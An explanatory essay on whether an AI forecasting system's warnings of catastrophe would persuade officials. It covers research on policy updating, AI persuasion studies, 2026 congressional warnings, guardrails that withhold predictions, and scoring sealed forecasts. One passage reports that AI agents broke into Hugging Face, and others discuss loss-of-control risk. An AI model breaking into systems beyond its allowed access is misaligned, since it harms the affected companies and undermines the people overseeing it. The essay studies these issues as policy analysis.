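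These difficulties would remain even if the predictor were honest and had no goals. When it has little data about a catastrophe, its forecast depends mostly on its prior, so two honest predictors with different priors could give the catastrophe probabilities of 5% and 40%. A legislator who disliked the forecast could reasonably ask who chose the prior.

Trusting AI forecasts could also make officials less careful. Suppose an official thinks the risk is 15%, but a predictor estimates 1%. If the official gives both estimates equal weight, his own falls to 8%. Since forecasters have tended to underestimate AI, the first trusted forecasts may well reassure governments that ought to be worried.

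### How do officials respond to evidence?

Researchers have studied how officials respond to new evidence, though mostly about schools, taxes and aid, where nobody expects a catastrophe.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the most encouraging result, from experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But reminder letters cost very little and bring in money, and no powerful industry campaigns against them.

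For *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians figures comparing public and private providers of services. The politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their existing views about privatisation. The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this, but the politicians' existing views had more influence when they saw more evidence. A predictor might therefore fail to overcome politicians' doubts by giving them more reasons to believe its forecasts.

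In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville report that policymakers changed their beliefs more when a programme's results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to the results' uncertainty. Both habits would be a problem for a forecast of disaster, which is very bad news and usually very uncertain.

The form of a forecast matters too. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals the chances of success for risky operations, either in words or as numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to approve the operations and keener to gather more information. This favours a predictor, which always gives a number. But an official might see a law restricting AI companies as the risky action and ask for another study instead.

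None of this shows how much a forecast of 40% would change an official's mind. The even odds in the calculation are a guess, and the Danish result suggests that politicians who oppose regulation would give a predictor much worse odds.

### Informing people and persuading them

If officials are slow to accept a true forecast, the owner may be tempted to have an AI argue for it. This would probably work, at least for a while. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, tested AI against skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. AI moved them about 14 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. The 56 elite debaters among the human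 persuaders, including four world champions, managed about eight points after eight hours of paid preparation.

The AI won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a person's writing speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had got wrong.

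This is a good reason to separate informing from persuading. A forecast informs an official only if different evidence would have led to a different number. An AI that would argue for 40% regardless of the evidence is like the construction firm that calls its crossings safe either way, and the official should keep his estimate at 5% however convincing the AI sounds. AI companies could also hire an equally persuasive AI to argue that the danger is imaginary, and the official would then mostly hear from whichever side had paid for more claims.

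The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. If the official's shift from 5% to 22.5% faded by the same proportion, he would be back between 7% and 8%, possibly before the legislature had voted. But the participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, and an official with expert staff and a predictor he can consult again might remember more.

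Honest answers can still mislead if the predictor's owner chooses which ones to publish. She might ask about the risk in 20 ways, varying the period and the definition of a catastrophe, and publish only the highest estimate. To prevent this, officials could agree on the questions beforehand, publish every answer and let critics question the predictor themselves.

### The warnings of 2026

Governments heard many warnings about AI in 2026, all from people rather than AI systems. Those warnings are the closest thing to a test of how officials respond to an alarming forecast.

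In April, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel of American and Chinese researchers at the Capitol. All four panellists agreed that warnings like Geoffrey Hinton's were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. One panellist, David Krueger, said that three years of warnings had produced little response from governments.

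In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that this had suddenly gotten some lawmakers' attention. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, in an interview on the public television station TPT, thought people listened to Coxon because he was leaving the industry and no longer had a stake in it. This is mildly encouraging for Bengio's project, since his Predictor isn't supposed to have a stake in anything. But its owner might, and officials would probably judge the Predictor partly by who had built it.

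Paul Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe, but he came to see a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk. An official might reasonably give more weight to a warning from someone who used to be hopeful, because that person isn't just repeating an old opinion.

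A week later, Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. When asked how long they had to act, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). The MIT physicist Max Tegmark thought lawmakers were taking the danger more seriously (Cirrone, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, 2026).

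Binding action looked possible for a few weeks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the committee responsible, said the two parties had not agreed on a bill. He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the November elections.

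Democrats then won both houses of Congress. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party group on AI safety with over two dozen House members, and a bill that may require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI helps to build its successors. Senator John Hickenlooper was less impressed with the record so far, saying, "There’s a perception that we haven’t done anything" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

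The warnings therefore seem to have changed some minds and put AI on the agenda, but by the start of December they hadn't led to a federal law that could stop a developer. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hinton called the breach a "little Chernobyl". Some lawmakers may have reacted to that more than to any forecast.

It is also unclear whether a higher number would have changed much. No regulator would license an airliner with a 5% chance of crashing in the next year, so a 5% chance of a global catastrophe is already a strong reason to act. An official who gives that estimate and does nothing may not quite believe it, may think a national law would hand the lead to another country, or may fear losing the next election. A better forecast could help with the disbelief, but it wouldn't remove the other obstacles.

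Governments have acted on a scientific forecast before. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them, which every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But reaching that agreement took 13 years, and by then scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Industry could also replace CFCs with other chemicals. If Hinton is right about the year, governments would have to act much faster on AI, probably before anyone could show them the damage.

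### Would a guardrail release the warning?

Even a forecast that officials would believe must first pass the predictor's own safeguards. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed that a second copy of Scientist AI withhold a prediction if releasing it would influence the world in ways that break ethical guidelines, for example by influencing an election. But a warning can restrain rivals only by influencing people. If a trusted predictor had announced a 40% risk in October 2026, it might well have changed some votes in November.

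The guidelines would have to say what kinds of influence are acceptable. Weather services and central banks publish forecasts that change what people do, and few people object as long as nobody chooses the numbers to produce those changes. The same standard would suit an AI predictor, and Bengio's training method is meant to meet it by never rewarding an answer for its consequences. The predictor's owner could still time an announcement to suit a party, so a fixed publication date would help prevent that.

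The test that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 is friendlier to warnings, because it blocks an answer only if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by too much. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 40% if officials hear nothing, and that a warning would lead them to cut it to 30%. The change in log-odds is then:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} - \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.44$$

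The log-odds fall, so the guardrail would release this warning. It might still block a warning if the specified harm included war and the forecast made one government more likely to bomb another's data centre. Blocking it wouldn't be neutral, because officials who asked about a catastrophe and received no answer might guess why.

### A forecast that nobody can score

Officials mainly need to know how likely a catastrophe is if they do nothing. A predictor that forecasts what will actually happen would take their reaction into account. Its forecast might be 10% because officials are likely to act, and they might then see the low number and decide not to. They can avoid this problem with the counterfactual query, by asking what the risk would be if nobody heeded the warning. But once they do heed it, nobody can find out whether the answer was right.

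Suppose the predictor says 40%, the official still gives it even odds against his own 5%, and strong action would cut the risk to 10% if the predictor is right or 1% if he is. Depending on what happens that year, he should then trust it as follows:

| What happens | Chance that the predictor was right |
|---|---|
| Officials act and there is no catastrophe | 48% |
| Nobody acts and there is no catastrophe | 39% |
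| Nobody acts and there is a catastrophe | 89% |

After a successful warning, he should trust the predictor almost exactly as much as before, but voters may be less patient. Engineers spent years repairing computers that might have failed at the start of 2000. Very little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were necessary. A government that paid for a halt in AI development would face the same argument every year that passed without a disaster, and might lift the halt for that reason even if the halt had prevented one.

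Armstrong and O'Rorke's design scores an oracle only on answers that nobody sees. Nobody would want to use that for a warning of catastrophe, but officials could use a version of it for smaller events. They might have the predictor seal its forecasts of minor incidents, such as whether an AI agent will get into a computer system it wasn't allowed to use, and open them afterwards. Suppose it gives ten unrelated incidents a 40% chance each, the official would have given each 5%, and four of them happen. The evidence then favours the predictor by:

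$$\frac{0.4^4 \times 0.6^6}{0.05^4 \times 0.95^6} \approx 260$$

An official who started with even odds that the oracle's forecasts were trustworthy would reach odds of about 260 to one in a few months. But those odds would apply to forecasts of minor incidents, and the official would have to decide how far to trust a forecast of a catastrophe. Nobody can use a sealed forecast to prevent the incident, so officials could seal forecasts only of harms they were prepared to let happen.
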